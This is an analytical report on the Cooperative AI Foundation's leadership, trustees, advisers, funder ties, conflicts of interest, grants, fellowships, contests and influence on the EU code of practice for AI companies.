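Lewis Hammond led CAIF in its early years as acting executive director, alongside a chief operating officer, A. Bradbury. CAIF's accounts to December 2022 give 16 June 2023 as the date of Bradbury's departure, but its next annual report gives May 2023. The June date is probably the formal one, and Bradbury may have stopped working a few weeks earlier.

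CAIF used the vacancy to redesign its leadership. In July 2023 it advertised for a managing director on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Managing Director at the Cooperative AI Foundation*, and offered $5,000 to the first person to suggest the successful candidate. David Norman started as managing director in November 2023 and Hammond became research director. The two shared responsibility for finances, risk and partnerships, and worked with the trustees on priorities and the budget.

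Joint leadership made sense for a charity that needed both scientific judgement and ordinary management, since few people are good at both. But neither leader can overrule the other, so a serious disagreement has to go to a board of part-time volunteers.

CAIF seems to have replaced the post of managing director with that of chief executive. The last dated evidence of Norman as managing director is from 30 October 2025, when he and Hammond signed the announcement that Graepel had joined the board. By April 2026, CAIF was advertising for a chief executive. By late 2026, its website listed no managing director and no longer named Norman, but none of the post titles on its blog announced his departure. It's unclear whether he left before the trustees rethought the role or whether they decided on a chief executive while he was still there.

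The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) advertised for a chief executive to handle operations, finance, risk, fundraising and compliance with charity law, which is most of what a managing director would do. The chief executive would also manage "an executive team", so CAIF may yet appoint another executive to work beside Hammond. The new post is likely to be expensive by CAIF's standards. In 2024 CAIF's three most senior staff cost £192,898 in total, including pensions. Only one employee earned more than £60,000, in the £90,001 to £100,000 band, which is close to the bottom of the range advertised for the chief executive.

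A recruitment firm screened the applications, and the plan was for trustees to interview candidates in turn before the full board met them. The trustees chose Brigit Goebelbecker, who had spent two years on strategy at the UK AI Security Institute while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. According to Fernández Ashman, she had also worked on road safety in East Africa and helped to launch a cybersecurity programme worth over $100 million for New York City. Her background is in strategy and public policy, so CAIF will presumably continue to rely on Hammond, who remains research director, for scientific judgement.

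Goebelbecker was due to start in October 2026. The late 2026 team list did not include her, but this is weak evidence of a delay because CAIF updates its website unevenly. Her arrival means CAIF has to settle who approves grants below £50,000. Under the 2024 scheme, the executive team approves them, and at the time that team consisted of Norman and Hammond.

### No induction for trustees

Charities of CAIF's size must describe in their annual reports how they induct and train trustees. In its 2023 report, CAIF said it had no process for this because its five founding trustees still led it. The founders already knew the charity's mission, but expertise in AI or law doesn't teach trustees how to oversee a charity's reserves or its chief executive.

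CAIF planned to recruit trustees in 2024 and promised to have an induction process ready before they started. Recruitment was delayed, and in its 2024 report CAIF again admitted that it had no induction process and promised to have one ready before new trustees started in 2025. Two new trustees had already joined, in May and June 2025, when Hadfield signed that report on 29 July. Either CAIF had set up an induction process by then and forgot to update the text, or the new trustees started without one.

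## Trustees and advisers since 2021

The five founding trustees ran CAIF together from June 2021 until March 2025. By November 2026, the board consisted of two founding trustees, Allan Dafoe and Gillian Hadfield, and three who had joined in 2025, Audrey Tang, Jesse Clifton and Thore Graepel.

### The founding trustees

The Cooperative AI Foundation listed the five people on its 2021 web page without saying what they did. Two worked at universities, two at companies and one for the funder.

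Dafoe, the first chair, is a political scientist who was running GovAI at Oxford in May 2021. He brought the research agenda that CAIF exists to pursue. He moved to DeepMind later that year but remained affiliated with GovAI and is now its president.

Hadfield was a law professor at the University of Toronto and directed its Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. She studies how groups develop rules and get people to follow them, a subject close to what Dafoe and colleagues call institutions. She has since moved to Johns Hopkins, where she is a professor of government and policy and a research professor in computer science.

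Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer, a post he still holds according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Eric Horvitz, MD, PhD*. He had been president of the Association for the Advancement of AI, the field's main American society, and a member of the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US government. He was also the founding chair of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies, universities and campaign groups together to discuss how to develop AI responsibly. He chaired it until 2023, when the Partnership on AI (2023) announced that an Apple research director would succeed him.

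When CAIF named Dario Amodei as a trustee, he was setting up Anthropic, which was announced more than three weeks later. He had been vice-president of research at OpenAI until the end of 2020 and had experience training very large AI models, which none of the others had.

Ruairi Donnelly, one of the trustees, was also president of the funder and chaired the board of the Center on Long-Term Risk.

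All five must have become directors on the day CAIF was incorporated, because a company has to report every later appointment and Companies House lists none for a CAIF director between incorporation and November 2023. The only officer to change in that time was the company secretary, who handles filings and similar formalities. Bradbury, the chief operating officer, replaced Amrit Sidhu-Brar in November 2022, and Michelle Virgo, who manages CAIF's staff and operations, took on the role in September 2023. CAIF's 2023 report, which the trustees approved in June 2024, lists the same five people.

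### The changes of 2025

After its delay in recruiting trustees, the Cooperative AI Foundation set a target in its 2024 report of at least one new trustee in 2025, to "further broaden the range of experience" on the board. Four changes followed in seven months:

- On 1 March Amodei resigned, which left four trustees.
- On 15 May Tang joined, and Hadfield took over as chair from Dafoe, who stayed on the board.
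- On 6 June Donnelly resigned and Clifton joined.
- On 2 October Graepel joined.

CAIF explained why it chose Tang and Graepel, but gave no reason for the two resignations, the change of chair or the choice of Clifton. Its blog has separate posts welcoming Tang and Graepel, but no post title up to October 2026 mentions the other changes.

Tang is a programmer who served in Taiwan's government from 2016 to 2024 and became its first digital minister. Official records use the name Feng Tang. *Audrey Tang Joins Board of Trustees* (Norman and Hammond, 2025) highlights Tang's part in building Join, a government website where citizens can propose and discuss policies. It credits the site with easier access to tax software and revised rules on cancer treatment. Tang is now Taiwan's cyber ambassador and advises on international cooperation over digital governance.

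Norman and Hammond hoped that Tang would help connect CAIF's academic research to practical uses. They also expected the research to benefit from Tang's work on "plurality", the use of technology to help people collaborate across social differences. CAIF was interested in this subject before Tang arrived, and in April 2023 it had already held a workshop on AI for institutions with the Collective Intelligence Project, attended by about 25 people. The work has since become more prominent, and CAIF has helped to fund a nine-month project to build a testing ground of simulated citizens. Tang's appointment probably strengthened CAIF's interest, though CAIF hasn't said which projects Tang influenced.

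Norman's title in the signature under the notice is now "fmr. Managing Director". CAIF must have edited it later, which confirms that he has left the post.

Graepel, who co-wrote both of the field's founding papers, had recently returned to Google DeepMind from Altos Labs, a company that tries to reverse disease by rejuvenating cells. According to the foundation, he leads a team working on "post-AGI futures", meaning what may happen once AI can match people at most intellectual work. He earlier contributed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, and to research on how well people's digital records predict their private traits. He also holds a part-time chair in machine learning at University College London and has served on the board of the Partnership on AI.

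CAIF gave a fairly general reason for choosing him, saying that he brought wide experience at a critical time, when AI agents were beginning to interact. The choice also made practical sense because Amodei's departure had left the board short of people who had built advanced AI systems.

Clifton, Macroscopic's grantmaking officer, had previously been a research analyst at CAIF, which in early 2022 also listed him as affiliated with North Carolina State University. The change looks like a handover from one of the funder's people to another, because he joined on the day Donnelly left, although CAIF's report does not describe the seat as the funder's. Donnelly had been an executive, whereas Clifton has done research on the problems CAIF funds others to study.

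Amodei may have given up the unpaid seat on the board because of the demands of running one of the world's leading AI companies. Donnelly left well over a year after the press reported his early purchases of FTX tokens in 2023, so the timing gives little reason to think the coverage led to his resignation.

### When Horvitz left

Horvitz was the third founder to leave the board. In May 2026, CAIF's website still listed him as a trustee, but a copy of its charity register entry did not.

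The register is better evidence than the website because trustees have a legal duty to tell the Charity Commission when their charity's details change, and no such duty applies to a website. By 24 November 2026, CAIF's website also listed the same five trustees as the register had in May, without Horvitz.

A company-data page that copies CAIF's Companies House filings still listed Horvitz as a director in early November 2025. Companies have 14 days to report a change of director, and CAIF took two to twelve days to report each of its other changes that year. Horvitz therefore left between late October 2025 and May 2026. He overlapped with Graepel, so for a time CAIF had six trustees, the most it has had. CAIF published no reason for his departure either.

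According to the latest evidence, the board members at the start of December 2026 were Hadfield, Dafoe, Tang, Clifton and Graepel. Fernández Ashman had quoted Hadfield as chair in September.

### How the mix of trustees changed

The table sorts the trustees by their main job at each date. Companies House records are little help with this, because they list Dafoe's occupation as "engineer" and Horvitz's as "IT professional".

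| Date | Academia | Companies | Government | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021, as announced | Dafoe (Oxford), Hadfield (Toronto) | Amodei (Anthropic), Horvitz (Microsoft) | None | Donnelly |
| End of 2021 to February 2025 | Hadfield | Amodei, Dafoe (DeepMind), Horvitz | None | Donnelly |
| Early November 2025 | Hadfield (Johns Hopkins) | Dafoe, Graepel (both Google DeepMind), Horvitz | Tang (Taiwan) | Clifton |
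| November 2026 | Hadfield | Dafoe, Graepel | Tang | Clifton |

Employees of AI and technology companies held two of the five seats on CAIF's board at the start. That rose to three when Dafoe changed jobs within months of the announcement, and they were a majority for most of CAIF's existence. They now hold two of the five seats.

Until 2025 the three company trustees came from DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft. There are now two, both from Google DeepMind. The table counts only each trustee's main job, so it leaves out Graepel's academic post in London.

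Tang is the first trustee whose main job is in government, although Horvitz had advised the US government for years. The funder has had one board seat throughout.

The trustees' expertise has also shifted. Amodei and Horvitz had spent their careers in AI research, and Graepel is now the only trustee who has. Clifton has studied conflict between AI systems and Tang can program, but the present board knows more about law, politics and public administration than about building AI. It is therefore better suited to CAIF's growing work on governance than to judging technical grant proposals.

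The trustees also live far apart for the board of a British charity. In November 2025, the company-data page listed the homes of five directors, one each in Sweden, the United States, Taiwan, Canada and England. English law allows this, but the distance makes meeting in person expensive. CAIF planned to bring the whole board together in 2025 to work on a new strategy.

### The advisers

CAIF had seven advisers in November 2026, the same seven as in May. All of them do research on AI.

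| Adviser | Post in November 2026 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Noam Brown | Researcher, OpenAI | AI for poker and Diplomacy, and models that reason at length |
| Vincent Conitzer | Professor, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford | Game theory for AI agents |
| Jakob Foerster | Associate professor, Oxford | How learning agents shape one another's behaviour |
| Edward Hughes | Chief scientist, Inherent | How agents learn from each other, as people do through culture |
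| Natasha Jaques | Assistant professor, University of Washington, and senior research scientist, Google DeepMind | Agents that learn from people and from other agents |
| Kate Larson | Professor, University of Waterloo | Multi-agent systems and group decisions |
| Joel Leibo | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Social dilemmas and simulated societies |

Four of the seven have university posts and four work for companies, with Jaques in both groups. Hughes has left DeepMind for Inherent. According to GovAI, Inherent's chief executive is Tantum Collins, who was Hughes's co-author in 2020.

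The advisers' knowledge is also useful to CAIF outside grantmaking. Leibo, for example, helped build Melting Pot and Concordia, the simulated environments CAIF used for its research contests in 2023 and 2024. In Melting Pot, agents trained by trial and reward must deal with unfamiliar partners. Concordia puts language-model agents into scenes like those of a tabletop role-playing game.

Several advisers were involved with CAIF long before they were appointed. People who are now trustees or advisers gave or shared five of its seven seminars in 2022. Conitzer, Leibo and Hughes gave three, and Hadfield and Clifton gave or shared two others. None of them spoke at any of the fifteen seminars between June 2025 and November 2026, so CAIF can evidently now find speakers well outside its original circle.

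The adviser role became official in 2024, as far as CAIF's reports show. In 2023 CAIF had an "informal circle of advisors", which it enlarged through conversations around that July's retreat for senior researchers. It expected some of them to take on official roles in 2024. Advisers are not company officers, so no public register records when each started.

CAIF's website also lists three "affiliates": Tilli; Akbir Khan, who once received a small CAIF grant and now works at Anthropic; and Chandler Smith, a doctoral student at Oxford. CAIF lists them separately from the advisers and does not mention them in its rules for deciding on grants.

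Advisers make recommendations but can't approve or block a grant of any size. The trustees could make a £120,000 grant even if all seven advisers opposed it. They would probably hesitate, though, because on many technical proposals the advisers know the research better than almost anyone on the board.

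## Independence from the funder and from AI companies

One of CAIF's five trustees, Jesse Clifton, works for Macroscopic Ventures, which provides nearly all of CAIF's money. Two more, Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel, work for Google DeepMind, which builds the kind of AI systems that CAIF pays researchers to study. None of the grants CAIF had published by July 2025 went to a company or to a trustee's own research group. But about 31 per cent of the money from those grants went to projects led by people who now advise CAIF, and CAIF hasn't said who took part in the decisions to fund them.

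### The funder's seat on the board

Someone from the funder, first Donnelly and then Clifton, has sat on the board since CAIF became a company. CAIF hasn't said whether the funder has a right to this seat or the other trustees wanted each man on the board.

A donor that has promised millions of dollars has a legitimate interest in how the charity spends the money, and a trustee will notice problems earlier than a donor who waits for the annual report. Clifton has also researched conflict between AI systems, so he would be a plausible trustee regardless of his employer. CAIF also benefits if somebody at Macroscopic understands its work well enough to argue for renewing its funding.

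The main objection is that the funder could steer CAIF's research agenda. Clifton has only one vote in five, but the other trustees may be reluctant to overrule him while the four-year funding commitment is running out and nobody has announced a new one. Most of this pressure would remain if he left the board, because CAIF would still depend on one donor, Macroscopic, which could attach conditions to its grants or decline to renew them. A second large donor would therefore make CAIF more independent than replacing Clifton would.

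The seat itself causes a narrower problem when CAIF's interests differ from Macroscopic's. In talks about a new grant, CAIF would want plenty of money with few conditions, and Clifton's two jobs could put him on both sides of the negotiation. The board must also decide how hard to look for other donors, and whether to support projects that Macroscopic has also funded, such as Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon. CAIF has not said whether Clifton or Donnelly stayed out of any of these discussions.

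### Trustees and advisers at AI companies

Four of CAIF's seven advisers also work for companies. Joel Leibo and Natasha Jaques are at Google DeepMind, and Noam Brown is at OpenAI. CAIF listed the fourth, Edward Hughes, as a Google DeepMind employee in May 2026, but by November he was at Inherent. In its 2024 report, CAIF said it wanted to work with leading AI companies so that research on cooperation would inform what they do. People inside the companies can help with that, and they often know what new systems can do before outsiders do. They also bring useful tools, such as the simulated environments from DeepMind that CAIF used for its research contests.

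Company employees might favour research that helps their employers sell products. CAIF has some protection against this. It says in its guidelines for applicants that it is unlikely to fund work aimed at commercially valuable results, because such work can usually attract other money.

Reluctance to fund criticism is harder to guard against. A trustee who works for Google DeepMind might hesitate to approve a study of whether Google's agents collude against customers, and researchers might not propose one if they thought he would read it. No summary in CAIF's published grant list describes an investigation of a particular company. This is only weak evidence of reluctance, since CAIF mostly funds general technical research and doesn't publish the proposals it rejects.

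CAIF has sometimes criticised AI companies or asked more of them. Anderson's 2026 post on its blog discussed failures by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, although Brown works for OpenAI. In 2024, when three of the five trustees worked for AI or technology companies, CAIF helped to draft the European Union's code of practice for such companies. It argued that the code should cover multi-agent risks, and reported that later drafts contained most of its additions. But adding a category of risk to a code is a fairly mild request, and neither example shows how CAIF would respond to a serious failure at Google DeepMind.

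Macroscopic, CAIF's funder, has invested in Anthropic. Research that damaged Anthropic's business could therefore reduce the wealth that pays for CAIF. The size of the investment isn't public, so it is hard to judge how much this matters.

### What the law asks of a conflicted trustee

English law allows a donor's employee to sit on a charity's board, but that trustee must vote for what is best for the charity, even if the employer would prefer something else.

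The Companies Act 2006 requires CAIF's trustees, as company directors, to use independent judgement and avoid situations in which a personal interest, or a duty to someone else, could conflict with the company's interests. They must also tell the other directors if they have an interest in a deal the company is considering. A charity's board can authorise a conflict only if the articles allow it, and conflicted directors' votes don't count.

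Under the Charity Commission's guidance, trustees should declare a conflict, prevent it from affecting the decision and record what they did. A trustee who stands to gain financially should normally leave the discussion and not vote. The guidance is more flexible about conflicts of loyalty, where a trustee gains nothing personally but owes a duty to another organisation. The other trustees can let that person stay if they think the risk to the decision is low.

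CAIF's trustees are unpaid, so their conflicts are mostly conflicts of loyalty. The Charity Commission's register lists two relevant policies that CAIF reports having, one on trustees' conflicts of interest and one headed "Conflicting interests". It gives only their titles, so it doesn't show when CAIF expects a trustee to withdraw from a discussion.

Some grant-makers publish more than CAIF does about conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving, the large American donor formerly called Open Philanthropy, publishes a summary of its internal rules. This *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that staff members' ties to the groups they fund can provide useful knowledge as well as create conflicts. The same point is the best argument for CAIF's choice of trustees and advisers, and a similar summary from CAIF would let outsiders see how it limits the conflicts.

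### Why the accounts report no related-party transactions

The Cooperative AI Foundation stated in the notes to its 2024 accounts that it "has not entered into any related party transaction during the year". It received $3.0 million from Macroscopic that year, while Donnelly was a trustee. The statement can still be correct, because the accounting rules define a related party quite narrowly.

Under the rules for British charities, a charity's related parties include its trustees and senior managers, their close relatives, and any organisation that one of these people controls. An organisation can also be a related party if it controls the charity or has significant influence over it, meaning the power to take part in its financial and operating decisions. But two organisations are not necessarily related just because they share a director.

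Donnelly was one of the funder's four board members in 2021, which alone would not have given him control of it. It's unclear whether he still had a position there in 2024. A right to appoint a trustee would strengthen the case that Macroscopic had significant influence over CAIF, but no public document shows such a right.

A donation from a related party counts as a related-party transaction. The charity may report all such gifts as a single total if the donor attaches no conditions that could significantly change the charity's activities. CAIF evidently concluded that Macroscopic was not a related party. Its auditor, Griffin, checked whether the disclosures were complete and raised no objection.

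The note is therefore good evidence that CAIF had no dealings in 2024 that it classed as related-party transactions, such as buying services from a trustee's company. It is little help in judging the funder's influence, because a funder can have influence without such transactions. The trustees' report at the front of the accounts names Macroscopic as the donor but lists Donnelly without mentioning his connection to it. CAIF's website, however, gives Clifton's job at Macroscopic beside his name.

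### Where the grants went

The Cooperative AI Foundation had published details of 12 grants by December 2024 and added five more by July 2025. The 17 grants total about $3.7 million, at $1.27 to the pound, $1.08 to the euro and 10 cents to the Swedish krona. The table sorts them by main topic.

| Topic | Grants | Approximate total | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents learn or come to cooperate | 8 | $1.62m | Carnegie Mellon, Oxford, University College London, Cornell, Bonn, Harvard, New York University, Washington |
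| Measuring or judging cooperation | 4 | $1.43m | MIT, Stanford, Michigan, Washington with Berkeley |
| Helping groups of people decide or negotiate | 2 | $0.45m | Harvard (both) |
| Coercion, spite and threats to peace | 3 | $0.20m | Uppsala, Center on Long-Term Risk, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute |

American universities received 84 per cent of the money, although CAIF is British and accepts applications from anywhere. Three separate teams at Harvard each received a grant. Ariel Procaccia is using one to work out how an AI system can serve a group whose members want different things. The system learns each person's preferences from their behaviour, then combines them by a form of voting or by choosing the outcome with the highest product of everyone's satisfaction. Finale Doshi-Velez is using another to build AI tools for negotiators in humanitarian crises and plans to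 test them with working negotiators.

The topics CAIF has funded give little sign that the funder pushed it towards its own concerns. Macroscopic wants to reduce risks from conflict and malevolent people, but only about 5 per cent of the money went to the table row closest to those subjects. This is a crude test, because some projects in other rows also deal with conflict. Conitzer's laboratory, for example, studies how to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems. The funder may also have had no need to push, because it chose a charity whose mission already suited it.

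The grant with the closest connection to the funder's trustees is £74,344 for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Donnelly chaired CLR's board in 2021 and Clifton was a researcher there in 2022. The project, led by Mia Taylor, studies goals that depend on what happens to others, such as spite. It tests whether an AI model is more likely to acquire such a goal in later training if its earlier training data contained more behaviour consistent with it. The research is well within CAIF's mission and could show developers how to train agents inclined to cooperate.

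CAIF published the CLR award less than seven weeks after Clifton replaced Donnelly on the board, so one of them was a member when CAIF made the award. CAIF has not said whether either man still had a role at CLR at the time or whether either took part in the decision.

None of the 17 listed grants names a trustee as its recipient. Two universities on the list have employed trustees, but neither case looks significant. Dafoe worked at Oxford for part of 2021, when CAIF's grant to Jakob Foerster's laboratory there began, but in a different research group. Graepel has a chair at University College London, but CAIF made its £10,000 grant there in 2023, about two years before he became a trustee. The list doesn't cover family or other personal ties between recipients and trustees, so it can't be used to rule them out.

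### Grants to people who now advise CAIF

Three of the seven current advisers have led projects funded by CAIF. Conitzer received $500,000, Foerster and Christian Schroeder de Witt received £166,370, and Jaques shared $450,000 with Sergey Levine of Berkeley. These awards come to about $1.16 million, or 31 per cent of the published total.

All three projects apparently began before CAIF had official advisers, so CAIF may have got to know these researchers by funding them and only later asked for their advice. But CAIF already had informal advisers when Jaques's project began in 2023, and it hasn't said who they were.

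About 60 per cent of this money went to Conitzer and Foerster, whom CAIF apparently chose without an open competition. On an early grants page, CAIF described Foerster's new laboratory and told other researchers that the foundation was "not yet in a position to accept grant applications". Backing two well-regarded laboratories was a quick way for a new charity to get started, but it also meant that the first large sums went to people CAIF's founders already knew. Conitzer, for example, had helped Dafoe organise the 2020 workshop.

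Advisers to the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) can apply for its grants. In its 2025 guidelines, CAIF says that external reviewers will "play an important role" in assessing applications from its advisers, affiliates and contractors. It refers to its conflict policies but doesn't explain whether an adviser must leave the Grantmaking Committee for that round, or what happens if a trustee's group applies. Banning advisers from applying would exclude some of the best researchers in a small field. CAIF could easily state beside each award whether the recipient is an adviser and who made the decision.

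The same question arises with doctoral fellowships. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, Foerster supervises two of the 14 fellows that CAIF chose from 240 applicants. He runs one of the better-known laboratories in the field, so this could easily happen without favouritism. Fellows get money for travel and computing, and the highest-ranked can also receive up to $40,000 a year for living expenses, for up to three years. CAIF doesn't say which fellows get money for living expenses or whether Foerster had any part in the selection.

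### The 2026 joint funding call

CAIF's partners in the June 2026 call for research on interacting AI agents are Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google.org. Their announcements do not give each partner's share of the $10 million. The partners do not appear to have pooled all the money, since the application rules in CAIF's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* allow the "specific party or parties" funding a project to add their own conditions. CAIF could therefore be paying for several projects, a share of some, or none.

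Schmidt Sciences runs the application process. It is separate from Google, though its co-founder Eric Schmidt used to run the company. The partners consider applications jointly, but the rules don't name the judges or cover disagreements between the partners. One criterion is whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. Companies can't lead a project, but they can take part in one led by a university or nonprofit.

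CAIF's clearest contribution to the call is its report on multi-agent risks, one of the three papers that inspired it. The other two came from Google DeepMind and ARIA. The partners expected to tell applicants their decisions in autumn 2026. As of 26 October, CAIF's blog had no post about awards.

Schmidt Sciences' research agenda, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, gives mixed evidence about whether working with Google discourages criticism of the company. It invites researchers to look for weaknesses in existing systems for communication between agents, and it names A2A, a standard that Google introduced in 2025, as an example of systems that tend to put usefulness ahead of security. But it gives lower priority to building replacements for established systems, on the grounds that adoption would be difficult. That reasoning may well be correct, but the choice also suits the companies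 whose systems are already in use.

The call has changed CAIF's dependence on Macroscopic little so far, because no partner has announced any money for CAIF itself. But it brings CAIF closer to Google DeepMind. The company used to be connected to CAIF mainly through people who worked for both, and it now has a say in choosing projects under a programme that carries CAIF's name.

Dafoe and Graepel have a conflict of loyalty whenever the trustees discuss the partnership, including how to divide its costs. If CAIF's share comes from Macroscopic's grants, Clifton may also have a conflict. Only Hadfield and Tang would then have no tie to either organisation, and CAIF's articles determine whether two trustees are enough to make a decision.

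## What the foundation reports achieving and what outsiders say

CAIF's published results mostly describe what it did and how many people took part. CAIF says it is too early to measure the long-term effects. Few outsiders appear to have assessed CAIF publicly, so nearly all the evidence about its results comes from CAIF itself. One claim, about its influence on a European Union code for AI companies, can be compared with the code's final text, which supports it fairly well.

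### How CAIF measures success

In its report for 2023, the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote that it judged its success mainly by whether it had completed its planned activities. It completed seven of the ten activities it listed for 2023 and nine of the eleven for 2024.

This is a reasonable way to tell whether a young charity is well run, but completing an activity doesn't mean it worked. CAIF marked "Refine CAIF's grantmaking process" as complete in 2023, then used the refined process for a year, spent less than half of its grant budget, and redesigned the process again.

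The foundation intended its first impact report, published in March 2025, to start a yearly comparison of results with expectations. Tilli wrote of "many early indications that our work seems promising", but the examples in her summary are nearly all activities rather than results. Eighteen months later, the foundation had not announced a second report on its blog.

### Three grants from 350 applications

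The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) received a little over 350 applications to its main grant programme in 2024 and funded three, or less than 1 per cent. In a post that December, the foundation said that a large majority of the proposals were out of scope. If four-fifths were, about 70 were relevant, and CAIF funded roughly 4 per cent of those.

Lack of money did not limit CAIF's grantmaking. CAIF funded three proposals but accepted none as first written. One had been revised, and the other two came with conditions.

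CAIF mostly blamed its own communication. It had deliberately described its scope as broadly as it could, and many researchers evidently misjudged what it wanted. Some rejected applicants with little chance of success took any feedback as encouragement and applied again, while several with promising ideas did not reapply, even though CAIF had encouraged them.

The process took a lot of everyone's time. CAIF's senior technical staff spent so long on it that other work suffered, and most of the outside experts were volunteers. Every applicant had to write a full proposal. If each proposal took just two working days, applicants together spent about three years of full-time work competing for three grants.

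Another possible explanation is that few researchers had good projects in such a young field. Clearer instructions would do little to produce more of them, though the summer school and the doctoral fellowship might, but only over several years.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's changes for 2025 dealt mainly with the communication problem. Applicants now had to choose from a list of research areas. The foundation said in its guidelines that it would generally not consider work on aligning one AI agent with one person. It was also less interested in work on agents that share a goal, because it thinks the most important failures happen when goals differ. It preferred research that could benefit very large numbers of people over narrower uses such as coordinating self-driving cars.

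CAIF now asked applicants to start with a proposal of no more than two pages. It would invite a small number of them to write a full version and let them answer reviewers' comments before the final decision. This should let CAIF fund some good ideas with fixable faults, of the kind it had previously turned down. However, most people rejected at the first stage no longer learn why.

CAIF also added an early-career track, with grants of up to £100,000 for projects lasting up to a year. It considers how much the money would help a promising researcher's career as well as the merits of the project. The first grant went to Sophia Hatz for her work on measuring AI coercion. She was already an associate professor, while CAIF had expected most applicants to be within two or three years of finishing a doctorate. The rules allow some flexibility, but this award is little evidence of whether the track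 attracts newcomers.

The early results of the redesign are mixed. By 22 July 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) had published three grants for projects starting that year and said it had made four more. That is at least seven in under seven months, compared with three from the main programme in all of 2024. But the three published 2025 grants total about £150,000, while the three from 2024 totalled £657,000. One of the published 2025 grants, for a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, is partly meant to raise awareness among diplomats, so it may not have come through the open call, which excluded advocacy. CAIF's post doesn't give the number of applicants, so it can't be used to compare the new success rate with the old one.

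### The fellowship

CAIF has published two different figures for applications to the first year of its doctoral fellowship. The impact report summary and the trustees' report both give 150, while the earlier *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* gives 177. The higher figure is probably right, because CAIF described the next year's 240 applications as a 35 per cent increase, which fits 177 but not 150. The lower figure made CAIF look less popular than it was, so the mistake was more likely carelessness than exaggeration.

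CAIF chose 16 fellows in the first year and 14 in the second, and the success rate for applicants fell from about 9 per cent to 6 per cent. The applications show that CAIF can reach doctoral students and that they want its support, but not how much the fellowship changes what those students do.

Many of the first 16 fellows were already close to CAIF's work. Six had supervisors who have received CAIF grants, including two fellows in Vincent Conitzer's laboratory, and a seventh, Chandler Smith, was working for CAIF as a research engineer. Most of these seven would probably have studied cooperation anyway, though the fellowship may have given them more time or computing power.

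CAIF judged 30 per cent of the first year's fellowship applications, about 50, to be relevant and of high quality, so some 30 good candidates missed out. If CAIF checked in a few years what they and the fellows were working on, it could estimate how much difference the fellowship had made. This would be a better test than the number of applications, though still imperfect, because CAIF presumably picked the candidates it thought strongest, and with so few people only a large effect would be visible.

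### The summer school and the contests

The best-known figure from the summer school is that 74 per cent of those attending in 2024 felt more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI. With 46 attendees, that is about 34 people if everyone answered. Most had just started a related doctorate or hoped to start one soon, and they had chosen to spend four days on the subject in California. The figure measures self-reported motivation, which can fade after a good course. CAIF could now ask the same people what they went on to do.

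The Cooperative AI Foundation's report is also slightly imprecise about the retreat for senior researchers. In one place the foundation says that a majority of "respondents" to its survey thought the event had led to new projects or collaborations, but in its list of achievements it writes "participants", which is equivalent only if all 38 replied.

Attendance at the summer school has fluctuated. It had around 50 students in 2023, 46 in 2024 and more than 65 in 2025, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*, and 45 in 2026, according to the foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap*. Neither post includes survey results. In 2026, three of the four people on the winning project team were CAIF fellows, and so was the winner of the poster prize. This is a good sign for the fellowship, since its members are staying in the field and producing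 work, but it is weaker evidence of how well the school recruits new people.

The contests come closest to CAIF's mission, because they test how well AI agents cooperate. The 2024 Concordia Contest drew 878 entries from 197 participants, and 15 beat the best "baseline", an existing agent used for comparison. CAIF's wording doesn't make clear whether these were 15 entries or 15 participants, so the share could be 2 per cent or 8 per cent. With hundreds of attempts, a few could also have beaten the baseline by luck. Even the real improvements were in agents built for a text-based game, and nobody has shown that they carried over to products people use.

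CAIF mainly wanted the contest to build a community of researchers, and the entries are better evidence of that. CAIF says the previous year's contest was also popular, with 672 entries from 117 teams.

### The EU Code of Practice

CAIF's most specific claim of influence is that most of its additions on multi-agent risks went into later drafts of the EU's code of practice. The code helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. In 2024, CAIF presented a shortened draft of its multi-agent risks report to the consultation and joined two of the groups that helped draft the code. The European Commission released the final code on 10 July 2025, and signing it is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

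The final safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists tendencies of AI models that could lead to large-scale harm, including "colluding" with other AI systems and "mis-coordination or conflict" with them. Collusion, miscoordination and conflict are the three kinds of failure in the report by Hammond and colleagues. The chapter also lists interactions with other AI systems as a possible source of risk.

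This match makes CAIF's claim believable, but many other people were trying to influence the same text. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) drew on nearly 430 submissions, and nearly a thousand stakeholders were due to discuss it, according to *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the general purpose AI*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. Some of them may have suggested the same risks. CAIF's report doesn't list the additions it proposed, so readers can't check that a majority were included. The ideas lasted, to CAIF's credit, even though the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned that feedback accepted at that stage might not reach the final version.

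Where the ideas ended up also limits their effect. The code names four risks that every company signing the safety chapter must treat as systemic:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Failures between AI agents are not on that list. They appear among the possible sources of risk that a company considers when it looks for other dangers. A company whose agents might learn to fix prices together would have reason to consider collusion, but it could decide that the danger wasn't systemic, which it could not do with cyberattacks. So CAIF probably helped get multi-agent risks into the code, though in a fairly weak position.

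### What outsiders say

Members of the Effective Altruism Forum often discuss whether charities are effective, but none of the six posts listed on its page about the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is an evaluation of the foundation. CAIF's staff wrote five of them, four to advertise jobs, the fellowship or the summer school and one to announce the multi-agent risks report. In the sixth, a researcher reflects on a two-month project about commitment in games. The forum post about dual-use risks discussed earlier is more critical, but it is about the field's ideas rather than how well CAIF spends its money.

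The Charity Commission marks CAIF's reporting as up to date and on time, but this doesn't show whether its grants do any good.

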